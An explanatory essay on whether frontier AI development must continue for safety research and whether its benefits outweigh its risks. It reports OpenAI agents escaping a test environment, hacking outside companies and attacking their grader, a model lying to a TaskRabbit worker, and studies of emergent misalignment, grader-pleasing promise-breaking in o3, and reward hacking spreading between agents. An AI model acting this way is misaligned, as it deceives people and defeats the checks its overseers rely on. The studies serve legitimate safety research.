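# Whether AI development must continue in order to make AI safe, and whether its benefits already outweigh its risks

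## Two arguments against pausing AI

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems should temporarily stop making them more powerful. Supporters of a pause want time to learn how to keep the systems under control. Opponents often cite competition with China or the difficulty of enforcing a pause, but two of their objections would apply even if every country agreed to a pause and complied. The first is that nobody can learn to make powerful AI safe without powerful AI to study, so a pause would stall the research its supporters want. The second is that AI already does far more good than harm, and a pause would give up some of that good for little gain in safety.

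An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, a process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the program does well on a large body of text, images and tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies, often called frontier labs, build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Capability means what a model can do, whatever people use it for. For example, a model that can find flaws in software has that capability whether its user wants to repair the software or break into it. Developers raise capability by scaling, which here means using more computing power and data and better training methods.

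Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. The concern is that a badly designed system might resist human control and gather power or resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. Safety research is the broader effort to reduce the chance of harm from AI. It includes alignment, interpretability (examining a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers), testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and building safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with a weapon.

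### What a pause would forbid

The first prominent proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Staff at the institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wrote it in consultation with AI experts including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter.

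The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says that the institute sought no ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market, and that it expected the pause to affect very few companies. It suggests measuring how powerful a system is by the total computation used to train it, so that a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. During the six months, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and developers would work on making existing systems more reliable and easier to interpret. The FAQ cites as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them.

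A pause in this sense is a halt to training models more capable than those that exist, while existing models stay in use. Hospitals could keep their AI tools, companies could build new products on existing models, and safety researchers could keep studying those models. The boundary is not exact, because a finished model also becomes more useful when it runs on faster chips or has longer to work on a problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a much stricter proposal, concentrates on training because controls on how people run finished models would have to be more invasive.

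People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to pause it. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They split between a pause timed for just before dangerous AI arrives, a pause until a regulator is in place, a total stop, and no pause at all. The organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Many of the debaters had signed the letter calling for one, but each had done so to show support for something else.

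### The research argument

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose a race to build advanced AI, nevertheless give a clear account of the case for going on. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set it out, progress in alignment may depend on progress in frontier AI, in which case slowing the one also slows the other. With the unstated steps filled in, and each premise marked as factual (evidence could in principle settle it) or as a value judgment, the research argument runs:

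1. Sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe unless people learn how to make it safe. (Factual)
2. Someone will build such AI sooner or later, and a pause can only put off the day. (Factual)
3. Safety research cannot get far without AI systems more capable than those that exist. (Factual)
4. A pause would keep such systems from researchers, so the danger would be about as great at its end as at its start. (Factual)
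5. The new systems would add less danger than the research on them would remove. (Factual)
6. AI policy should above all make catastrophe less likely. (Value judgment)

Conclusion: AI development should not pause.

The argument that AI development must continue in order to make AI safe depends mostly on the claim that safety research needs stronger systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this claim. First, stronger systems are better to study, because a result from a weak model may not carry over to a model that matches or surpasses people. Second, stronger systems may be able to do safety research themselves. OpenAI at one time planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then use it to align more powerful systems. Either reason could fail while the other holds, since current models might be good enough to study but not good enough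 to do the research, or the reverse.

The argument that AI development must continue in order to make AI safe depends on the assumption that someone will build dangerous AI in any case. If the world could permanently stop developing such AI, nobody would need to learn how to align it. But according to Astral Codex Ten, most participants in the 2023 debate thought any pause would be temporary, because chips and training methods would keep improving until almost anyone could train a strong model.

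The argument also has a weaker and a stronger version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the weaker one, that if a pause also slows safety research, it improves safety less than its supporters hope. This makes a pause less attractive but not harmful. The stronger version, that a pause would do harm, needs a further premise, for instance that chips keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when training resumes and researchers lose the chance to correct mistakes step by step. Nora Belrose, who argued in the debate that a pause would backfire, made both points. Others accepted that researchers do better work with advanced models and concluded only that the pause should come later, when there is more to study and the danger is close. On their reading, the research argument is about timing and could support a pause in a later year even if it counts against one now.

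### The benefits argument

People who make the benefits argument start from what AI does for its users now. Its steps are these:

1. The good that AI does today exceeds the harm it does today. (Factual as to the amounts, a value judgment as to how to weigh them)
2. More capable AI would bring further benefits. (Factual)
3. The chance that building it leads to catastrophe is too small to outweigh those benefits. (Factual as to the chance, a value judgment as to how much risk is acceptable)
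4. A pause would delay the further benefits or forfeit them. (Factual)
5. Other things being equal, people should have benefits sooner rather than later. (Value judgment)

Conclusion: a pause would do more harm than good.

AI's present surplus of good over harm is not enough by itself to justify rejecting a pause, because existing models would stay in use and continue to do whatever good they do now. The institute's letter even presented this as an advantage, a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it has and adapts to them. A pause would give up the improvements that would otherwise have come, and today's benefits matter mainly as evidence of how large those improvements would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list faster economic growth, cures for diseases and better decisions among the possible gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good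 as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. But they say these gains depend on AGI being aligned and on people putting it to good use, so even the benefits argument assumes that somebody has solved the safety problem.

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds the most extreme version of the small-risk premise. Fortune's *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026) reports that in a television interview in September 2026 he put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at zero and called for companies to put engineering effort into safety instead of frightening the public. Nvidia supplies much of the hardware for AI's expansion and would lose business in a slowdown. Huang's position has also shifted. The Next Web's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) points out that weeks earlier he had said companies should pause or pace their work if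 they felt out of control.

David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the 2023 debate, concluded that nearly all the disagreements in it were about predictions rather than values. But everyone in that debate feared catastrophe, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Values probably matter more when people who fear such an event disagree with people who mostly expect cures and growth. They have to decide how many earlier cures would justify a small added chance of 100 million deaths, and they can't settle that by experiment.

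### Holding both at once

A critic who uses both arguments ends up with one policy and two accounts of the danger. In the first account it is serious enough for safety research to be the main concern. In the second it is small, or at any rate outweighed. A little notation shows where they pull apart. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if development goes on, and *q* the chance if a pause comes first and development then resumes. Let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe and *B* the benefits that the pause would cost, in the same units. By expected value, going on is better when

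*B* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

People who make the research argument believe that *p* is smaller than *q*. If they are right, the right-hand side is negative, and continuing is better even if it brings no benefits. Those who make the benefits argument can accept that continuing is riskier than pausing, as long as the added risk is small. If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as the pause, continuing is justified only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points.

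If *p* and *q* are both set to Huang's figure of zero, the research argument has no force, because there is no danger for the research to remove. If both are large, the argument is strong, but a mistake about which is larger could do more harm than any plausible benefit could offset. A permanent stop would bring *q* close to zero, so the research argument would not apply, and the benefits lost for good would have to outweigh the whole of *p* to justify continuing.

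The two arguments are compatible, but a person who holds both must explain how they fit together. One explanation is that the danger depends on what people do, and is grave if they build carelessly but small if research keeps up. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, gives this explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

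Another argument is that the risk is large but worth taking. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance of ruin or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50 percent. He did not conclude that development should go at full speed, because short, well-aimed pauses might reduce the risk from AI without raising the risk of ruin or decline without it. The hazard (the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) could also be tiny with today's models and climb steeply with later ones. In that case, present benefits could exceed present risks while safety research remained urgent.

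None of these stories justifies a critic in interpreting each new event to suit the argument at hand. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Such an episode supports the belief that safety researchers can learn from capable models, but it is equally strong evidence against the belief that the risk is negligible.

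### The replies, and who holds what

Supporters of a pause or a slowdown answer in two ways. First, they argue that safety research does not need stronger systems, at least for now. Researchers are far from learning all they can from existing models, so a halt or a slower pace would give them more time and still leave them plenty to study. Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, now holds a similar view of what safety research needs.

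The other answer uses the benefits camp's low estimate of present risk to argue against rapid scaling. If today's models do limited harm, much stronger models are not needed to remedy it. The catastrophic danger comes from systems that do not exist yet and that scaling would create, so building them quickly to learn how to control them would create the problem before anyone could solve it. A person can accept this argument and still doubt that researchers have much left to learn from current models. The argument is weakest against the claim that someone will build dangerous AI anyway. If that is true, low risk today offers little reassurance, and the best course may be to face the danger early and with good tools.

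As of late 2026, critics of a pause include Huang, President Trump and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Trump has said he will not stifle AI's growth, and Zuckerberg maintains that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to set its own safe pace (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Advocates of pacing want to slow capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. They include Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the more than 1,200 lab employees who signed a statement in July. Much of their concern is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same.

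Advocates of a full stop want it to have no fixed end date. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, with 134,015 signatories, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes restricting some AI research as well as training, because more efficient methods could eventually make dangerous AI possible on ordinary consumer computers, which inspectors would miss if they watched only data centres.

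## Capable models as objects of study

One reason to keep building stronger AI models is that weak ones make poor subjects for experiments. Suppose researchers want to know whether a training method stops a model from deceiving its users. A model too weak to keep a false story straight will hardly ever deceive anyone, even without the training, so the experiment can't show whether the method works. A slightly stronger model may deceive people clumsily, which lets researchers test the method against clumsy deception, but a capable model might deceive in another way, for instance by behaving well whenever it detects a test. A safety result from a weak model may therefore mean little for a strong one, because the weak model may lack the behaviour being studied or show it for different reasons.

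### Belrose's case

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues against a pause partly because of this problem. Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, describes alignment work as a feedback loop in which researchers look at how a model behaves, choose and apply a correction, and look again. They need the loop because people almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, and Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well.

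Her argument depends heavily on that last claim. Users could trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, and some people took this as proof that it was not aligned. Belrose called it a failure of robustness, the ability to resist deliberate manipulation. In her sense, a human assistant who tries hard to do what an employer wants is aligned, even if a con artist can fool them. Leaving such failures aside, she found it hard to imagine a much better aligned GPT-4. If she was right, researchers who had only GPT-4 would soon have had little left to correct.

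Belrose also pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and spent their time on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. She called this period the last "pause" and thought it had gone badly. Her examples were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked mainly on theory, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which an AI system has to learn what a person wants while helping that person. In her view these efforts achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expected a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories become orthodoxy because there are no experiments to refute them.

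Belrose opposed a pause mainly for reasons other than the research argument. In the discussion under her essay, she put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at 1 to 2 percent. She worried more that enforcing a global pause would lead to tyranny. Her next concern was a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended. She listed the effect on research last, as a possible benefit of pausing.

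### The replies in 2023

Several people who answered Belrose denied that researchers would run out of work. In the comments on her essay, Chris Leong said there were plenty of experiments to run on existing models. Greg Colbourn guessed that GPT-4 alone could provide material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. A commenter called Larks proposed that researchers spend six months catching up and then allow a little more progress to test their ideas. These were guesses, and nobody listed specific experiments. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who weakly opposed a pause, asked whether Belrose really believed that researchers had run out of useful work. His own research drew on data from neuroscience, and he said he could have done it in 2017.

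Belrose conceded to Leong that she did not literally expect a return to pure theory, only research of considerably lower quality. Leong was not worried by that either, because Leong thought the field already leaned so heavily towards experiments that a little more theory would probably help.

Zach Furman pointed out a more basic weakness in her historical comparison. He agreed that the early research was less useful than later work but doubted that the reason still applied. Early researchers did not know what kind of system would lead to advanced AI, so they had to guess. By 2023 most people expected it to come from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, and a pause would not make them forget that. Leong added that very few people worked on alignment in the early years, which could also explain the slow progress. The years before GPT-3, when the field was tiny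 and had no capable models, are therefore weak evidence about how a much larger field would do with GPT-4 to study.

The participants also disagreed about how bad the early record was. Belrose had cited a review by Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, as evidence that assistance games had little to do with modern AI. Shah replied that this misrepresented his view. He said ChatGPT and its rivals behave much like the assistants that Russell's group had described, though he doubted that the group's theory had caused this. Alex Turner, whom Belrose also cited, did think the work was mostly irrelevant. Tom McGrath, who had studied how the game-playing system AlphaZero works internally, said he would take one year of current progress over ten years of research from before 2018. His judgment supports Belrose on the value of having good models to study, but it does not show that researchers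 had learned all they could from the models they already had.

Jack Malde accepted that alignment research would suffer during a pause but asked how much that mattered, since capability research would stop too. This may be the most damaging reply. A pause gives researchers extra months with today's models. If development then resumes at its old pace, they get the next model later but have just as long with it as they would have without a pause, so even mediocre research during the pause is a gain. The pause would do harm only if the extra months left researchers with worse ideas than they started with, as Belrose feared, or if development restarted so abruptly that they lost time with later models.

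### The same premise in 2026

Three years later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic started from much the same premise and argued for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that proposals to pause made little sense in 2023 because their supporters had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" In his account, models then could not act coherently as agents that carry out tasks on their own, and they were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. He argues that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like trying to study human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

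He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

Models have changed enough to make such a reversal reasonable. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. They also misbehave in ways that researchers could not have studied in GPT-4. In Amodei's account of OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026, the agents acted as a swarm, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the grader that was scoring their work.

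Amodei and Belrose both thought that researchers had little to gain from more time with the models of 2023. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already well aligned, while Amodei thinks such models were too weak for their alignment to reveal much. The incident fits Amodei's explanation better, because it suggests that chatbots' good behaviour did not reliably predict how later agents would behave.

He probably underrates the older models. Belrose's essay quotes Microsoft's Bing Chat telling a user, "My rules are more important than not harming you." In the comments, Joe Collman mentioned a test in which the evaluation group ARC Evals got a model to lie to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. These were crude examples of hostility and deception, but researchers could have studied them. The comparison with bacteria is also less damning than it sounds, because biologists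 have learned a great deal about human genes from bacteria, though nothing about human psychology.

If safety research needs models that can misbehave in interesting ways, people who lack such models have a reason to keep building. Once they have them, the same premise gives them a reason to slow down and study them. Amodei thinks that time has come, and so does OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

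Amodei still opposes a pause, but none of his stated reasons is that researchers need stronger models. If current models offer as much to study as he says, researchers could keep learning from them during a pause as well as a slowdown. They might even learn faster, because a pause could free more people to work on existing models. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier lab stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and product work.

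### How capable is capable enough?

Amodei's change of mind could be repeated with every generation of models. If the models of 2023 were bacteria and those of 2026 are a gold mine, somebody in 2029 could call the models of 2026 bacteria and say that serious research can only now begin. A lab that makes money from new models has an obvious motive to find the current ones not quite good enough. Supporters of a pause are tempted to say of every generation that researchers already have plenty to do. Either claim is worth little unless the person making it can say what evidence would disprove it.

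How capable a model must be to be useful for study depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how a network stores facts may be able to work with a small model, while one testing whether a training method prevents skilled deception needs a model that can deceive skilfully. Experiments can show which findings depend on scale. A specific claim such as "this model cheats on programming tasks often enough for us to study why" can be tested, whereas "models are now good enough to study" is too vague.

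One practical rule is that researchers do not need a stronger model to start work on a dangerous behaviour if an existing model reliably shows it and nobody can explain or correct it. By this rule, current models are capable enough for work on cheating and unauthorised hacking. Researchers could still make an honest case for building a stronger model to study dangers that no model has yet shown.

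Anyone who argues that safety research requires training a more capable model could put that argument in writing before training begins. The document would describe the experiment, explain why existing models do not allow it, and say what result would change how developers train or test their systems. Outsiders could later check whether the lab ran the experiment. A lab that had failed to run the promised experiments on three generations of models would find it hard to cite safety research as its reason for training a fourth.

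There is also an upper limit on how capable these models should be, because a model can be very informative and still too dangerous to build. Astral Codex Ten calls a pause just short of that limit a "surgical pause" and notes that nobody may know when to begin it. Its supporters suggested being very conservative about the timing, but pausing well before the limit means giving up the most informative models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He thinks the driver should stop, and that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour would not be enough.

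In a comment on Belrose's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman tried to quantify the range between the two limits. He supposed that powerful AI would arrive in 2030 from a training run of 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations, compared with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4. He thought some of the problems Belrose foresaw, such as labs evading the rules and other countries overtaking the United States, would arise under a cap of 10<sup>23</sup> but probably not under a cap of 10<sup>28</sup>. He concluded that pauses should have a high cap.

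A high ceiling would also address much of Belrose's complaint about research. A cap of 10<sup>28</sup> would let researchers study models trained with 500 times as much computation as GPT-4, and it would still be a factor of 100 below the imagined danger point. Stein-Perlman also suggested a cap that starts near 10<sup>26</sup> and doubles every year, which would take almost seven years to reach 10<sup>28</sup>. But he admitted that nobody knows where the danger point is, and better training methods would keep lowering it.

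According to 龙玥 (Long Yue), in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese report on Amodei's September interview with CBS, Amodei said that independent evaluators working inside the labs could tell companies what pace of development the evaluators can keep up with. That could help set a speed limit. How fast evaluators can work seems easier to establish than whether a model has crossed some threshold, since evaluators know how far behind they are even when they do not know where the danger begins.

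### Whether findings carry over to stronger models

Even if everyone agrees about the threshold, the research argument for building the next model looks weak, whether or not findings carry over from one model to another. Its supporters say that findings from weak models may not hold for strong ones. In that case, findings from the next model may not hold for the one after it, let alone for a system that far surpasses people, and each new model also brings the danger closer. If findings do carry over well, researchers can use the models they already have.

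The usual reply is that findings carry over to slightly more capable models, so researchers should proceed step by step. To see why this could work, suppose a safety method that works on one generation of models has a 75 percent chance of working on the next, independently of earlier generations. If nobody checks along the way, the chance that it still works five generations later is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 percent. If researchers test the method at every generation and repair it when it fails, they never have to rely on it for more than one untested generation at a time. But the method still has about a 76 percent chance of failing at least once in those five generations, so working step by step is safe only if people notice each failure, survive it and repair the method before they go on.

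Belrose thought they usually could, as long as progress was gradual and each system was only modestly more powerful than the last. She was also optimistic because of how models are trained. Developers use gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly calculates how to change each of a model's internal numbers to improve its score, then makes a small change. She argued that because the calculation covers the whole model, a secret plan to harm people would be almost impossible to hide from it, and training would tend to remove the plan. Byrnes was not persuaded. He compared a trained model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Developers can change every number in it without understanding what it does.

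Rafael Harth asked what would happen if future AI were dangerous for reasons that current systems do not exhibit, so that experiments on current systems gave no warning. Belrose answered that people need some reason to expect a new kind of danger that researchers could not handle as it arose, since otherwise anyone could invent one. McGrath suggested making the dispute testable by looking for early, clumsy forms of the behaviour. If models deceive badly and detectably before they learn to deceive well, researchers will have something to study in time. Collman thought such experiments could show that deception happens but was much more pessimistic about using them to rule out every form of it.

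Events since then give both sides some support. The OpenAI swarm was the kind of early warning McGrath hoped for, since the failure was obvious, hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, researchers have at most a year to find the cause, fix it and check that the fix holds in stronger models. Developers who start training the next model before that work is finished have abandoned the step-by-step method, even if they still cite it. Following the method means waiting at each step until the fixes are done, which could take long enough to amount to a pause in development.

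People disagree about how long the repairs would take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems helping them. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei makes the more modest claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They could both be right, because a fall from 20 percent to 5 percent, for example, would be a great reduction but would still leave far more risk than Lifland would accept.

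Researchers could narrow this disagreement without training new models, because they already have several generations of them. They could develop a safety method on an old model, without looking at its successors, and then try it on each successor in turn. If most methods still worked three or four generations later, years of work on today's models would probably prepare people for much stronger ones. If most failed on the first successor, researchers would learn less about superintelligence from Lifland's long slowdown than he hopes, and they would need to test each new model for a long time before anyone built the next.

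## Which safety findings needed the most capable models

Published studies partly show whether safety research needs the most capable models, because researchers report which models they tested. If it does, its important findings should appear only in frontier models. If a finding also appears in a small model that anyone can download, researchers could keep studying it during a pause.

A finding's first appearance in a frontier model is weak evidence that it needed one, because researchers usually try new ideas on the best model they can get. Better evidence is whether anyone later found the same thing in a smaller model, and how strong it was there. "Smaller" usually means fewer parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. But a model can also gain capability from longer training at the same size, or from working in a team, and some findings depend on those instead.

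### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence against the need for scale comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which means they gave it a short extra round of training on chosen examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect and showed that wrong advice on subjects from health and law to car maintenance also caused it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

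In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether the effect depends on model size. They took 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment.

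The researchers ran the experiment twice with different random seeds. Only two open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned both times. Across the open models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none).

Anyone who had repeated Betley's experiment on a small model would therefore probably have found nothing and might have dropped the subject. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. Larger models still did worse, with a correlation of 0.90, so scale strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. Part of this result may not be emergent, because reckless medical advice is close to the test's questions about harm and safety. On a separate test of truthfulness, 7 of the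 12 models got worse.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, produced the effect in a model with only 3 billion parameters, less than a two-hundredth the size of the largest model above. They trained one version on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports. On 168 questions outside the subject of their training, the versions gave misaligned answers 27, 35 and 27 percent of the time, respectively.

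A model this small is also easier to study internally. Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information between parts of a text. They copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned version into the original model and measured how far this pushed the original's internal activity towards a pattern typical of misaligned answers. Three heads ranked among the five with the largest effect in every version. When the researchers replaced the top five heads' output with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 percent in the medical version, from 51 to 13 percent in the financial one and from 42 to 11 percent in the sports one. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had much less effect. The replacement experiment used only nine questions, so the percentages are rough, but the researchers had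 located part of the cause of a behaviour first seen in a frontier model.

Small models also help researchers catch mistakes. Earlier studies suggested that a misaligned model recovers after seeing a few good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found the same in a 14-billion-parameter model. It recovered after about 40 examples of sound financial advice and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. The researchers then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the recovered model again. A control like this requires many training runs, which are much cheaper on a model of this size.

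Other groups have used mid-sized open models to look for remedies. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests ways to prevent and reverse the effect in models with 32 and 36 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's own remedy was to stop fine-tuning early. With insecure code, this avoided misalignment in 5 of 7 cases while the model kept at least 90 percent of the skill it was meant to learn, but with medical advice it never did. Here too, the training data mattered more than the size of the model.

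Any exact size threshold for emergent misalignment deserves some suspicion. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in different ways. A threshold of 200 billion parameters for insecure code may therefore reflect one set of test sentences as much as the models themselves.

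### Seeking the grader's approval

Reward-seeking supports the research argument better. Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

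*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described OpenAI's grader as rewarding a certain style of code and users as preferring the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Let *R*<sub>1</sub> be how often the first copy uses that style, and *R*<sub>2</sub> how often the second does. If *R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub> is positive, the model follows the grader's supposed preference over the users'.

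They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions absorbed documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others.

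In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. After reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. An early version broke it 40 percent and 24 percent of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

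An experimenter with only the early version would have seen a weak effect and could easily have underestimated the problem. But the two versions are the same model at different stages of training, so size cannot explain the change. The evidence also comes from one run of one model, and o3, which dates from 2025, was well behind the frontier by the time the study appeared.

Højmark and colleagues also measured reward-seeking in open models, which anyone can download. On short programming tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader by 33 percentage points on average. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of it in a way that led it to cheat on tests, and that version favoured the grader by 86 points. The same kind of training raised the figure for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15 points. Researchers who want a strongly reward-seeking model can therefore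 make one from an open model, though it may differ from a model that learned to cheat during ordinary training.

More capable models may show more reward-seeking, but they can also make it harder to measure. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model may recognise a direct question about graders as a test. One recent model, gpt-5.5, did so and wrote the code that users would want. The researchers doubt that their method will keep working if future models can detect implanted beliefs.

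### Cheating that spreads between agents

By late 2026 many AI agents worked in teams, which raised the question of whether one agent's bad behaviour spreads to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

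Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, with no work marked as accepted. In these networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. An AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat helped only partly, because about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat still copied it.

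Susceptibility does not follow capability neatly, although this finding seems to have had to wait for capable agents. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, but only from 17 to 58 percent in the newer gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw an accepted cheat. In other research that Vaid cites, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A model's training and the test setup seem to matter at least as much as the model's capability.

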